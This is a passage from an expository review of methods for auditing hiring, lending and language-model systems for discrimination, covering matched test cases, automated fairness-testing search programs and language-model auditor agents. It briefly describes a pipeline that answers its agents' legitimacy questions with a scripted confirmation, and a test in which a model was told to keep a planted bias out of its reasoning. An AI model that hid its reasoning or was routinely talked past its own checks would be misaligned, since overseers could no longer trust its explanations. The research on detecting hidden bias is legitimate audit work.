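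The analysis also has to account for differences between names within a group, usually with a name-level random effect. This term in the statistical model estimates how much results vary from name to name and widens the margin of error accordingly. Without it, the analysis would count a thousand résumés under one name as a thousand independent pieces of evidence about the whole group.

Neither step removes a difference that most of a group's names share, such as perceived class. To attribute an effect to race, the auditor needs names with similar perceived income and education across groups, or names from several classes within each group. An auditor who wants to know how a tool treats real applicants may prefer typical names, because real applicants' names tend to signal class as well as race.

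Crabtree and colleagues warn that photographs and direct statements of race may carry even more unintended information than names, or provoke a very different response. Tests that state race explicitly can also miss bias. Priest describes earlier research in which language models judged speakers of African American English more harshly, but did not show this prejudice when the text mentioned race explicitly.

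Affiliations can reveal a person's background even without a name. Chen and Xiao inserted a short passage about community involvement and interests into otherwise identical résumés. Models identified the intended background 76% of the time overall, 100% of the time when the signal was explicit, and between 9% and 69% of the time when it was subtle.

Models can also treat an affiliation as an achievement. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two résumés that were identical except for an added passage, the models chose the longer one about 65% of the time, even when the passage had no ethnic content. The right comparison is therefore a résumé with a neutral passage of similar length. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) tested pairs of equally qualified candidates, with demographics indicated explicitly, for example through extracurricular activities. Models favoured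 white men without justification at a rate of 0.14, compared with an average of 0.24 for other groups. The models might have been responding to race and gender, or partly to the activities themselves.

### Groups, intersections and context

Testing race and gender separately can miss a disparity that affects only some combinations of the two. Suppose a program adds 2 points for white men and Black women and deducts 2 points for white women and Black men. Men and women then have the same average score, as do Black and white applicants, but white women and Black men score 4 points below the other two groups. Morla and colleagues test combinations of race and gender for this reason.

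Combining attributes multiplies the number of versions. Priest combined two ages, three kinds of location, two levels of education and three of socioeconomic status, and so needed 36 versions of every complaint. With a fixed budget, more groups mean fewer base profiles or fewer repeats.

Everything around the profile should be the same for every copy, including the job description, the instructions and the candidate's position in any list. Ideally it should also match what the deployed system receives, because context and question format can change the result.

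Auditors can also lose the matching when they test only a subset of their cases. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* describes a side experiment that reworded the instructions for a subset of the hiring cases. The rewording seemed to shift ratings against Black applicants by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, but the subset contained different applications for different groups. When the researchers compared groups on shared applications, the effect was only −0.01. Sampling whole matched sets avoids this problem.

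### The ManpowerGroup pipeline

The August 2026 study by Yashwant and colleagues uses language models for most of this construction work. ManpowerGroup, the staffing company that employs six of the seven authors, has not released the code or the test cases.

One agent first writes résumés with no name, age, nationality or other identity signal, some suited to the job and some not. It then writes variants of each résumé that should keep the same skills and experience but add demographic information. The agents sometimes respond with a question about whether the request is for a legitimate audit, and the pipeline sends a scripted confirmation. Another model condenses each finished résumé into a structured summary with fields such as role, skills and education. Finally, an embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers, ranks candidates by how closely their summaries match the job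 description.

The worked example has 5 jobs, 100 base candidates and 10 treatments. The treatments are a neutral baseline and nine demographic variants. Nine metrics for each treatment give 90 results, and each result is graded pass, investigate or fail.

| Metric | What it measures | Pass | Investigate | Nine variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score change | Average shift from the baseline score | ≤ 0.02 | ≤ 0.05 | 0.001–0.007 |
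| Rank change | Average places moved, divided by 10 | ≤ 0.50 | ≤ 0.70 | 0.43–0.53 |
| Flip rate | Candidates who enter or leave the top 10 | ≤ 5% | ≤ 10% | 1.6–3.2% |
| Retention | Share of the baseline top 10 who stay | ≥ 0.80 | ≥ 0.70 | 0.84–0.92 |
| Impact ratio | Retention divided by baseline retention | ≥ 0.80 | ≥ 0.70 | 0.84–0.92 |
| Recall | Share of suitable candidates in the top 15 | ≥ 0.80 | ≥ 0.70 | 0.82–0.88 |
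| nDCG | How near the top suitable candidates rank | ≥ 0.80 | ≥ 0.75 | 0.78–0.84 |
| Equal opportunity | Gap in suitable candidates' selection rates | ≤ 0.10 | ≤ 0.15 | 0–0.04 |
| Equalized odds | Larger of the gaps for suitable and unsuitable candidates | ≤ 0.10 | ≤ 0.15 | 0–0.04 |

There were 86 passes, 4 results to investigate and no failures, which the report generator labelled "low risk". One of the four was a rank change of 0.533 for the variant representing an older woman with a disability. The other three were nDCG values, including 0.786 for the neutral baseline. The baseline has no demographic treatment, so its value reflects ranking quality, not bias. One of the two variants flagged for nDCG scored 0.793, slightly better than the baseline.

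Yashwant and colleagues conclude that auditors should use several families of metrics, since most of theirs missed the borderline findings. The advice is reasonable, but the 86 passes in their example are less reassuring than they seem. Seven of them compare the baseline with itself. Flip rate, retention and impact ratio also contain the same information here, because the shortlist always has 10 places for 100 candidates. With a shortlist of that size, even a flip rate of 3.2% means that 16% of the shortlist changed.

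A bigger problem is that the pipeline ranks each treatment separately, so candidates with a given cue compete only against others with the same cue. If the program deducted the same amount from all their scores, their order would not change, and the penalty would show up in only one of the nine metrics, the score change. The impact ratio has the same weakness, since every treatment fills 10 places by design.

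The "low risk" label is also easy to get. The overall score is the total of three points for each failure and one for each "investigate", divided by the maximum of 270. A score below 0.15 is low risk. A system that failed all nine metrics for one variant and passed everything else would score 27/270 = 0.10.

The study describes adding one demographic axis at a time, but each of the nine variants differs from the baseline on two to four of the five axes (sex and origin, age, distance from work, languages, and disability), so an effect could not be traced to any single axis. Some cues are also qualifications, such as speaking English as well as French, or having more years of experience. Some cues may never have reached the ranking model, because the structured summary has no field for name, age or address.

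Yashwant and colleagues present the results as a worked example from a single run, not as an assessment of any deployed product. They say repeated trials are needed before anyone relies on such results externally.

### Variants that change more than the cue

When a language model writes the variants, it may alter the applicant's apparent qualifications along with the cue. In this invented example, the auditor asked for a female version of an accounts assistant's résumé:

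| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Daniel Harris. Reconciled 40 supplier accounts a month and cut late payments by 12%. |
| Good variant | Laura Harris. Reconciled 40 supplier accounts a month and cut late payments by 12%. |
| Spoiled variant | Laura Harris. Helped the team reconcile supplier accounts and supported efforts to reduce late payments. |

The spoiled variant is consistent with the original, but it drops both figures and describes Laura as helping with the work rather than doing it herself. A program that ranks Daniel's résumé above this one may do so only because his is the stronger application.

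Such errors occur even when the instructions forbid them. Priest told two models to preserve every fact while rewriting complaints in different styles. Two other language models then compared a sample of rewrites with the originals. One flagged 3.3% of the sampled rewrites for changes that could affect the decision, and the other flagged 11.7%.

Even a few variants with factual errors can skew an audit, because the systems Priest audited responded 49 to 387 times more strongly to deliberate changes of fact than to writing style. At 49 times, if 2% of one group's variants contained errors as large as those deliberate changes, all in the same direction, they would create a false gap about as big as the effect of style.

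The simplest safeguard is to edit as little as possible. A program can insert a name or a passage and leave the rest of the text unchanged, as Chen and Xiao did. They also wrote two passages for each combination of background and signal strength, so that no result depended on a single wording.

Changing dialect or writing style takes more rewriting, so the auditor has to check the output. A judge, usually another language model, can compare each variant with its original and reject any that changes a relevant fact. Priest's judges did not see the target systems' decisions, and to qualify they had to flag at least 80% of a set of deliberately altered complaints. A separate exact check compared dollar amounts. When a judge rejects one variant, the auditor should drop or rewrite the whole matched set, because removing only that variant would leave the groups with different cases.

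Yashwant and colleagues check whether a variant's qualifications have changed by measuring how far the target system's score for it moves from the baseline. This can't distinguish changed qualifications from bias in the system, because either would move the score. Instead, a judge should read the text independently of the target system.

They also recommend using different model families to write the cases and to score them, because a model may favour text in its own style. They have not yet tested how much this matters. It also helps to have two models write the cases. In one of the systems Priest audited, style effects that held across both writers accounted for only about 1.6% of the variation between versions of the same complaint. Much of the rest depended on which model wrote the version and how it happened to phrase it, so an auditor using a single writer could easily mistake that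 model's habits for a response to the applicant's group.

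## Searching for inputs that trigger unequal treatment

Hand-built matched sets can reveal bias only in the kinds of case their author thought to write. Software testers instead use a program that searches possible inputs for discriminatory instances. Most of these programs test models that take tabular data, such as a loan application reduced to twenty numbered fields, and are usually meant to help a developer repair the model.

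The search is hard because there are so many possible inputs. One dataset that Du and Chen mention has 19 features, which allow about 4 × 10¹⁵ possible records.

### From random sampling to directed search

Themis, from 2017, draws inputs at random. Galhotra and colleagues ran it on 20 income and credit models, 12 of which came from research on avoiding discrimination. One of the 12 was a decision tree trained not to discriminate by gender. Its rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by only 0.52 percentage points, but changing gender alone changed the prediction for 11.27% of inputs.

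Random sampling works well when discriminatory instances are common. If they make up 1% of all inputs, 300 random draws have a 95% chance of including at least one. If they make up 0.01%, the chance falls to 3%.

Aequitas, which Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018) describe in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, adds a second stage that searches near any discriminatory instances the random draws find. Most models give similar answers to similar inputs, so more such instances probably lie close by.

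A hypothetical lender records income and savings, each on a scale from 0 to 9, and the applicant's group, A or B. It calculates 2 × income + savings, deducts 2 points for group B, and approves anyone with at least 18 points. Group B applicants therefore need 20 points before the deduction, so an application that scores 18 or 19 before the deduction is a discriminatory instance. Ten of the 100 combinations of income and savings score 18 or 19.

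| Step | Income | Savings | Points before deduction | As group A | As group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 2 | 7 | 11 | Refused | Refused |
| Random draw | 7 | 4 | 18 | Approved | Refused |
| Savings + 1 | 7 | 5 | 19 | Approved | Refused |
| Savings + 1 | 7 | 6 | 20 | Approved | Approved |
| Income − 1 | 6 | 6 | 18 | Approved | Refused |

The first two rows show global sampling, in which Aequitas draws applications at random, tries every value of the protected attribute on each, and keeps the hits. The other rows show local perturbation. Aequitas starts from a hit, moves a feature other than the protected attribute up or down by 1, and tests both groups again. It continues from the changed application even after a miss. In the toy model, a random draw is a hit one time in ten, and a random step from a hit leads to another hit one time in four.

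Aequitas has three strategies for choosing the steps:

- The random strategy picks both the feature and the direction at random.
- The semi-directed strategy picks the feature at random but adjusts the direction. Each feature starts with a 0.5 probability of moving down. In Udeshi and colleagues' experiments, a hit after moving down or a miss after moving up raised that probability by 0.001, and the opposite results lowered it by 0.001.
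- The fully directed strategy also adjusts which feature to change. When changing a feature produces a hit, the program adds 0.001 to the probability of choosing it again, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

Udeshi and colleagues tested six models that predict income from US census data, with gender as the protected attribute. On a model designed to be fair, 3.45% of random inputs were discriminatory, compared with 39.4%, 65.2% and 70.3% of inputs generated by the three strategies. On an ordinary support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, the share rose only from 0.18% to 1.22%. Retraining the six models with some of the discovered inputs added to the training data cut the estimated share of discriminatory inputs by an average of 43%.

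### Gradients, decision trees and synthetic records

Aequitas applies the same probabilities to every input, which limits how well it can direct its search. In the toy model, savings must rise to produce another hit from an application with 18 points but fall for one with 19, so no single probability for savings suits both.

In *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) choose the steps separately for each input. Their program, ADF, uses gradients, which measure how much a model's output responds to a small change in each feature. The auditor needs access to the model's internals to calculate these gradients.

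ADF starts from a real record and a copy with a different protected attribute. It changes the features that push both copies towards the decision threshold, so that one may cross before the other. In the toy model, the gradients are 2 for income and 1 for savings, so ADF would raise both. From an income of 2 and savings of 7, the points go from 11 to 14, 17 and then 19, which is a hit. (Savings stop at their maximum of 9.)

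Around each hit, ADF mostly changes features with small gradients, so that neither copy crosses the threshold. In the toy model, it would change savings two times in three, which would raise the chance that the next step is also a hit from a quarter to a third, except near the edges of the scale. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on neural networks, 40.9% of the distinct inputs that ADF generated were discriminatory, compared with 18.2% for Aequitas.

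Symbolic search is slightly older and works without access to the model's internals. It comes from software testing, where a tool records the conditions an input satisfies as a program runs, reverses one of them, and solves for an input that meets the new set. A neural network has no readable list of conditions, so *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues, 2018) builds a small decision tree using LIME, a tool that approximates a model's behaviour near one input.

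Suppose the tree explains the toy lender's approval of the second application by "income at least 7 and savings at least 4". Reversing the second condition gives "income at least 7 and savings below 4", and the solver might return an income of 7 and savings of 3. The method, often called SG, explores new areas by reversing conditions rated as reliable in the tree. Near an input that triggers unequal treatment, it reverses conditions rated as unreliable, because they are less likely to change the result.

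In 12 tests of logistic regression models, an average of 30.3% of SG's inputs were discriminatory, compared with 6.4% for Themis. SG found nearly all of its discriminatory inputs by searching around ones it had already found. In a test for gender bias on German credit data, for example, this search produced 597 of the 598 discriminatory inputs.

SG and ADF had almost equal success rates, 41.5% and 42.8%, when Zhang and colleagues ran each on neural networks for 500 seconds. ADF, which uses gradients, still found 6.5 times as many discriminatory instances as SG, which uses symbolic search, mainly because it was faster. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) develops the symbolic approach further.

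LIMI, from Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Imitator*, tries to make the inputs more realistic as well as easier to find. It uses a generative adversarial network, a model that learns from sample data to turn lists of random numbers into plausible records. The lists form what researchers call a latent space. LIMI works as follows:

1. Generate a million synthetic records and collect the target system's decisions and confidence scores.
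2. Fit a flat boundary in the latent space that roughly separates favourable from unfavourable decisions.
3. Move each list of numbers straight to that boundary, and take two further points, one on either side.
4. Turn these points back into records and change the protected attribute in each.

LIMI needs no gradients, but an outsider testing a commercial product might not be able to make a million queries. On average, LIMI found 9.42 times as many discriminatory instances as six earlier methods and worked 8.71 times faster. Xiao and colleagues report counts and speeds, but not the share of tests that succeeded.

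| Method | How it chooses cases | What the auditor needs | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis | At random | Decisions and the valid values of each field | 6.4% hits (Agarwal and colleagues) |
| Aequitas | Small steps around random hits | The same | 18.2% hits (Zhang and colleagues) |
| SG | Reverses conditions in an approximate tree | The model's answers and sample records | 30.3% hits (Agarwal and colleagues); 41.5% (Zhang and colleagues) |
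| ADF | Follows gradients | The model's internals and sample records | 40.9% and 42.8% hits in two comparisons (Zhang and colleagues) |
| LIMI | Moves synthetic records to an approximate boundary | Decisions, confidence scores and sample records | 86,065 hits on one census model, against 11,540 for ADF (Xiao and colleagues) |

The percentages are comparable only within a study, since the models and time limits differed.

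### Causally perturbed testing

All these methods treat the protected attribute as separate from the other features, although it can affect them, as age affects marital status. CausalFT, which Du and Chen published in October 2025, uses such links and can run on top of most existing search programs. It first uses the training data to build a causal graph of which features appear to influence which others. It then picks the feature that the protected attribute affects most strongly and that also affects the outcome.

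The search lets the two copies of a record differ on both the protected attribute and this linked feature, and perturbs only the other features. Du and Chen chose this design because the two often jointly affect a prediction. In a model of census incomes, the effect of age depended heavily on marital status but much less on education. A search that changes marital status as freely as education is inefficient and can lose the combinations most likely to reveal bias.

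Du and Chen compared search programs with and without CausalFT in 1,296 combinations of dataset, model, program and fairness measure. CausalFT improved the results in 1,209 of them (93%) and added at most about 270 seconds. In 64% of the combinations, it also did significantly better than a method that ranks features by correlation.

Part of this gain may come from a looser definition of a hit. If a model treats an unmarried 23-year-old and a married 33-year-old differently, marital status alone might explain the difference. An auditor should retest such a pair with only age changed before calling it a discriminatory instance.

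### Testing text with rules

A sentence can't be varied by adding 1 to a feature, so testers of language systems often use metamorphic testing, which checks rules for how the output should change when the input does. For example, replacing "Mr" with "Ms" in a loan request should leave the decision unchanged. As with Themis, the tester doesn't need to know the right decision.

*GenFair* (2025) applies this idea to language models. It makes 3,000 test sentences from 15 templates with gaps for three sensitive attributes. It then divides each attribute's values into classes and writes versions of each sentence for the different classes, so that the tests don't concentrate on a few groups. The tests can still miss bias that depends on phrasing outside the 15 templates.

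The order of the rules matters if each query costs money. If one rule fails in 0.5% of cases and another in 10%, a tester would need about 200 cases on average to find a failure with the first rule and about 10 with the second. The failure rates are not known in advance, but results from an earlier version of the system can suggest an order. Reordering helps only if the tester stops early, since the full set of tests finds the same failures in any order.

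A search can also change the wording around the sensitive term. Zhang and colleagues used ADF to do this with models that label online comments as toxic. ADF replaced other words with similar ones until swapping the sensitive term, such as one nationality for another, changed the label. After it found one such comment, 91.7% of the further variants it made were also discriminatory, but random replacement did nearly as well, at 82.7%.

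Such replacements can change what a text means. In one example, the program's ten candidate "synonyms" for "Jews" included "Christians", "Muslims" and "Nazis". Both copies get the same replacement, so the pair remains matched, but the result may be a sentence that nobody would write. Language models can write more natural variants and also run the search.

### Do the discovered inputs describe possible people?

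Searches can produce people who could not exist, such as Xiao and colleagues' example of a 10-year-old who gets a loan. ADF's validity check for tables doesn't prevent this because it only keeps each field within its own range, so it would accept a 17-year-old with twenty years of employment. *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) acknowledges that unrealistic cases can exaggerate discrimination, and suggests adding rules such as a minimum age for married people.

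Even a realistic record can become impossible when the protected attribute changes. For example, census records can list someone as a "husband", and changing only that person's sex produces a female husband. LIMI produces fewer unrealistic records by generating ones that resemble the sample data, but it still changes only the protected attribute. Xiao and colleagues checked that the average correlation between attributes was low, at 0.05 to 0.10 depending on the dataset, but the average can be low even when two attributes are strongly correlated.

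*FairLay-ML* (2024) tried to measure the resulting errors by manually checking whether 100 randomly chosen test cases were natural. Tests that changed only the protected attribute had a false positive rate of 20.4% and a false negative rate of 27.5%, so unrealistic changes can hide discrimination as well as exaggerate it.

The objection isn't decisive, because discriminatory instances also occur among real people. When Agarwal and colleagues switched off their search and tested four datasets, an average of 25% of the real training records were discriminatory, compared with 12% of random inputs. Zhang and colleagues found that changing one sensitive word altered the toxicity label of between 22 and 117 comments in each sample of 1,000 real online comments. LIMI's large counts also support this, since its records were closer to the original data than those of the other methods.

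Restricting a search to realistic cases can leave out people who may be most at risk of unfair treatment. For example, a generator trained on a lender's past customers will rarely produce the kinds of people the lender seldom served. Galhotra and colleagues also warn that limiting tests to real-world inputs can hide discrimination.

Auditors can also change related features along with the protected attribute, as *Fairness Invariants* (2026) does for some of the programs it tests. This makes the copies more believable, but if the decision differs, auditors can no longer tell which change caused it.

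An auditor can avoid most of the difficulty by testing real records first, where the law and the data owner allow it, and then searching for cases similar to them. Someone who knows the field should review the cases the search finds. A developer can still learn from impossible cases that the model responds to the protected attribute, but these cases should not count as evidence of how it treats applicants.

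### What a count of discriminatory instances shows

The developer can use a large and varied collection of discriminatory instances to retrain the system, and the collection may also show where the unequal treatment occurs, such as among applicants just below an income threshold.

The number of discriminatory inputs a search finds does not measure how common they are. On the model designed to be fair, 70.3% of the inputs that Aequitas searched were discriminatory, but Udeshi and colleagues estimated from random samples that the true share of all possible inputs was 3.86%. They treated every possible input as equally likely, so even the lower figure isn't a rate among real applicants.

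Different searches can find different numbers of discriminatory instances in the same model. In *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances*, Ma, Tian and colleagues (2022) gave four existing search programs better starting records, and the average number of instances found rose from 1,803 to 3,038. Duplicates can also inflate the count. Agarwal and colleagues found that Themis counted repeated test cases, and they had to correct its code before making their comparison.

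Even distinct hits may add little information beyond the first. A thousand applications that differ only by small steps in savings may all reflect the same flaw at the same threshold. A large count also doesn't show that either group is worse off overall. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) notes that these methods typically report that violations exist, without testing whether the gap between groups is statistically significant.

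A search can find no discriminatory cases even when they exist. When Xiao and colleagues tested support vector machines trained on census data, the search programs Aequitas and SG sometimes found no discriminatory cases in an hour. The researchers treated this as a failure of the test, not as evidence of fairness. An auditor who reports finding none should also report how many cases the program tried and whether it can find bias in a similar model known to be biased.

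## Using language-model agents as testers

Search programs such as Aequitas and ADF work well on numerical fields, but a person must still decide which trait to test, and the programs cannot write a believable letter or hold a conversation. Language models can do both, and researchers have used them as auditor agents to propose traits worth testing, rewrite questions in light of earlier answers, and act as users of a system that adapts to their behaviour. Each of these uses expands what the audit can test, but also makes its result depend on a second model with its own faults.

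### Proposing what to test

An audit that tests only for race and gender bias won't reveal that a lender's software responds to religion, or to how formally an applicant writes. ManpowerGroup's agents have this limit because they write variants for a fixed list of demographic traits. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) let a language model choose the traits as well. They look specifically for attributes that shift a model's decisions but don't appear as a reason in its reasoning trace, the working it writes out before it answers.

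Their pipeline starts from a set of cases, such as loan applications, and works as follows:

1. Sort the cases into 10 clusters of similar texts and take three from each.
2. Have a language model read these 30 cases, but none of the target system's answers, and propose concepts that might affect the decision, such as religious affiliation.
3. For each concept, have the model write instructions for adding it to a case and for removing it, then use them to make two versions of every case.
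4. Have a judge model reject concepts whose two versions differ in anything else that might matter.
5. Drop any concept that the target system gives as a reason in more than 30% of its answers to the original cases.
6. Send both versions of a growing number of cases to the target system and count the pairs in which only one version succeeds. (Stopping rules end the test early for concepts with a clear effect or little prospect of one.)
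7. Read the target system's reasoning in the pairs where the decision changed, and drop the concept if more than 30% of those answers cite it.

The effect size is the difference between the two versions' success rates. Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models released in 2025 on three tasks: Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4.

| Task and number of cases | What the models favoured | Models affected | Effect (percentage points) |
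|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring (1,336) | Female candidates | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Black candidates | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Better Spanish | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans (2,500) | Female applicants | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Racial or ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religions | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | Better English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loans | Formal tone | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Admissions (1,500) | Female applicants | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
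| Admissions | Racial or ethnic minorities | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

The religion result came from Claude Sonnet 4. In one case, the model approved one loan application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. It didn't mention religion in either explanation. The debt-to-income ratio was the same in both, but the model treated it as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. Over 2,500 applications, it approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 93 loans, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the answers where the decision changed. Someone who read only the explanations would probably have missed the effect.

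Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions that an attribute causes, and leave it to the pipeline's users to judge whether a shift is discrimination. In one of their less familiar findings, QwQ-32B offered more interviews to candidates with better Spanish, although the job descriptions didn't ask for any language. An employer might reasonably value the skill, or the model might be treating it as a sign of ethnicity. A follow-up test suggested an ethnic or cultural component beyond a general preference for multilingual candidates.

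All 22 of the gender effects favoured women, and all 21 of the race and ethnicity effects favoured minorities. These 43 effects are not independent, because the proposing model often suggested several ways to test one trait. The hiring results include six versions of the gender test, which variously swap pronouns, change "Neil" to "Neila" or insert phrases such as "male Director". Some pairs are also odd, such as the religion example, in which the applicant had a Hispanic name, Miguel Garcia, and a Hindu affiliation. The judge in step 4 removed 42% of the proposed concepts, but its ratings came within one point of human annotators' ratings only 80% of the time, so some flawed pairs probably got through.

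The pipeline reported nothing for Grok 4.1 Fast in admissions, but step 5 had already removed 87% of the concepts because Grok's answers mention demographic details so often. An answer that dismisses a trait as irrelevant still counts as citing it, so the pipeline can discard a trait that does affect the model's decisions. An auditor interested in all unequal treatment, hidden or not, should also test the cited traits and report them separately.

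To test the pipeline, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour certain attributes, and in half of the 80 tests they also told it to keep the preference out of its reasoning. The pipeline detected 34 of the 40 secret biases, identifying the direction correctly each time, and correctly filtered out all 40 open ones. When they ran the loan test on Gemma 3 12B with five random seeds, a gender effect appeared in every run and an English-proficiency effect in four. Repeated runs can't reveal bias on a trait that the proposing model doesn't generate, so people who know the field should also add traits to the list.

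### Adapting questions to the answers

In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) test the advice that chatbots give to users. They use the chatbots' answers to decide what to ask next, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues' proposing model never reads the target system's answers. The advice contains no approval or refusal to compare, so a language model has to judge whether the answers differ unfairly.

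Each question has a slot for the trait, as in "I am a {male/female} co-founder". The target system answers every version three times, since a single answer might differ by chance. The judge then reads all the answers together and scores the strength of any bias (B), how relevant the trait is to the question (R), and how openly the answers acknowledge the bias (A), each from 1 to 5. It also scores from 0 to 1 whether the difference arises because the system refused to answer for one group (F). With the settings that Staab and colleagues used, these scores combine into a measure of how useful the question is, called its fitness:

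Fitness = B × (6 − R)/5 × (6 − A)/5 × (1 − F/2)

Suppose the answers differ markedly (B = 4), the trait is irrelevant to the question (R = 1), the answers hardly acknowledge the difference (A = 2) and there are no refusals (F = 0). The fitness is 4 × 1 × 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, above the threshold of 1.8 for saving a question. If the question concerned a disease that mostly affects one sex (R = 5) and the other scores stayed the same, the fitness would be only 0.64. The search therefore moves away from questions where different answers are appropriate.

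After each round, the generator discards weak questions, writes more on subjects that scored well, and uses part of its budget to try new subjects. It can also reword a question or replace it with another on the same subject. This process of repeated variation and selection is a genetic algorithm.

Staab and colleagues ran the search against six smaller models for sex, race and religion, collecting about 50 questions for each combination of model and trait, or roughly 900 in all. They then removed questions that were badly formed, repetitive, irrelevant to the trait or direct requests for different treatment. They used the remaining 407 as a benchmark, CAB (Counterfactual Assessment of Bias), to compare nine other models.

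Average bias was fairly low. On questions about sex, scores ranged from 1.41 for GPT-5 to 1.95 for Qwen3-235B, on a scale with a maximum of 5. But more than 65% of these questions drew a biased answer from at least one model. When a user asked for an email proposing a fair split of a start-up's equity, Grok 4 gave a male co-founder 40% and the final say on key matters. It gave a female co-founder an equal 33% share and a role focused on team building, investor relations and collaboration.

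Replacing the explicit labels with names reduced the fitness scores by about 40% on average. The models may give less weight to a trait when a name merely suggests it, or they may sometimes fail to infer it. Either way, a benchmark that states everyone's race or sex probably overstates the bias the same questions would elicit in ordinary use.

Because CAB was built through a search, it can't measure how often users receive biased advice. It is better suited to comparing models, since the search did not target any of the nine models tested. Four of the model families used to build CAB also appear among the nine, but Staab and colleagues found no significant difference between a family's results on questions developed against its own models and its results on the other questions.

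Two later testers extend the adaptation over several turns. *DeepBias* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models that read images as well as text. It shows the model a picture of a person and asks something the picture can't settle, such as whether the person has trouble with new technology. The model can answer yes, no or "cannot determine". One agent writes the questions, and the researchers retrain it on those that exposed bias in a given model. Another agent rewrites each question over three turns in response to the model's replies.

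In the three models tested, the share of "cannot determine" answers to questions about age fell from 90–94% to 41–51%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B dropped from first to last in the ranking, and Gemma 3 27B rose from last to first.

Li and colleagues count any yes or no as biased, so these figures don't measure unequal treatment between groups. A model that answered "no" for young and old people alike would fail. The rewriting can also change the question. One sequence began with "Does this person have difficulty learning the latest technologies?" and ended by asking whether a volunteer would expect the person to need more help than others. A model might answer yes to the last version because it expects volunteers to be prejudiced. The researchers checked 1,500 questions by hand and passed 95.2% of them, but they checked only whether the questions concerned harmful bias and whether "cannot determine" was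 correct.

In *DyMT-ESB*, Hida, Kaneko and colleagues (2026) avoid this kind of escalation. They give a language model a stereotype, such as "women are emotional", and have it discuss related subjects with the target system without stating the stereotype outright. They tested six models with 240 stereotypes. Biased answers appeared, disappeared and sometimes returned, with no steady increase from turn to turn. Extending the conversations from five turns to ten raised the share of conversations with at least one biased answer by 7.9 to 11.3 percentage points, depending on the model.

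Some or all of that rise could be false alarms, because every extra answer gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of unbiased answers, independently at each turn, it would flag 9.6% of unbiased conversations by turn five and 18.3% by turn ten, a rise of 8.7 points without any bias. Hida and colleagues found moderate agreement between their judge and human annotators (0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), which is too low to rule out this explanation. They also did not rerun the full procedure, so it is unclear how much the figures would vary between runs.

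### Acting as users

A résumé screener usually considers each application separately, so an auditor can send it the same résumé under two names. But a social media feed depends on what an account has done before, and the posts it shows affect what the account does next. To test a feed for unequal treatment, an auditor needs accounts that behave alike but appear to belong to different groups. Human volunteers can't provide such accounts because their habits vary with their age. Scripted accounts are easier to control but tend to behave in simple, predictable ways.

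In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used language-model agents to run accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. They wrote 14 personas based on census data and a survey of political attitudes, and created 80 accounts for each, 1,120 in all. Each time an account encountered a post, GPT-4o read it along with the persona's description, then chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The accounts recorded more than 200,000 exposures to posts.

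The researchers randomly divided each persona's accounts into four groups of 20. Accounts in one group gave X the persona's own details. Each of the other groups changed one signal: the birth date for age, the display name for gender, or the internet address for location. GPT-4o received the same persona description in all four groups, so an account registered as 25 years old and one registered as 55 had the same rule for reacting to a post.

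Their actions could still diverge. If X showed different posts to the account that appeared older, the agent would click "like" on different posts, which might change the feed further. The measured effect includes this feedback, as it should, because real users would experience it too.

Each account split its time between the "For You" feed, whose posts X's algorithm selects, and the "Following" feed, which shows posts in reverse chronological order. For each kind of content, Morosini and colleagues subtracted its share of the Following feed from its share of the For You feed. If toxic posts made up 5% of For You and 4% of Following, for example, the difference would be 1 percentage point. They then estimated how this difference varied with the account's apparent age, gender and location.

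Averaged over all personas, the difference barely changed. Of 18 estimates, covering three signals and six kinds of content, only two were significant at the 5% level. Appearing older increased the difference for toxic posts by 0.80 points, and appearing to live somewhere more urban reduced it for polarising posts by 1.60 points. Neither result remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

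For individual personas, however, 26 of 252 estimates were significant at the 5% level, about twice as many as chance alone would produce. For each of the six kinds of content, joint tests also rejected the hypothesis that all the effects were zero. Effects in opposite directions can cancel out in the average, as the gender gaps did across the firms that Kline and colleagues studied.

This is still limited evidence that X treats some kinds of user unequally. Each persona's comparison has only 20 accounts on each side, and Morosini and colleagues describe this part of the analysis as exploratory. Effect directions are also hard to compare between personas, because the age change made some accounts appear older and others younger. The pooled analysis takes this into account, but the estimates for individual personas do not.

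The difference by political outlook was much larger. Compared with the Following feed, For You increased the share of toxic posts by 80% for left-leaning personas but did not clearly change it for right-leaning ones. But the two groups also behaved differently, so unlike the matched accounts, they don't isolate the feed's response to identity.

### Errors that come from the tester

GPT-4o predicted what each persona would like, and it may have relied on stereotypes. Morosini and colleagues point out that any constant distortion cancels when they compare accounts with the same persona. But this doesn't make the personas realistic, and X may treat a caricature of a conservative differently from an actual conservative.

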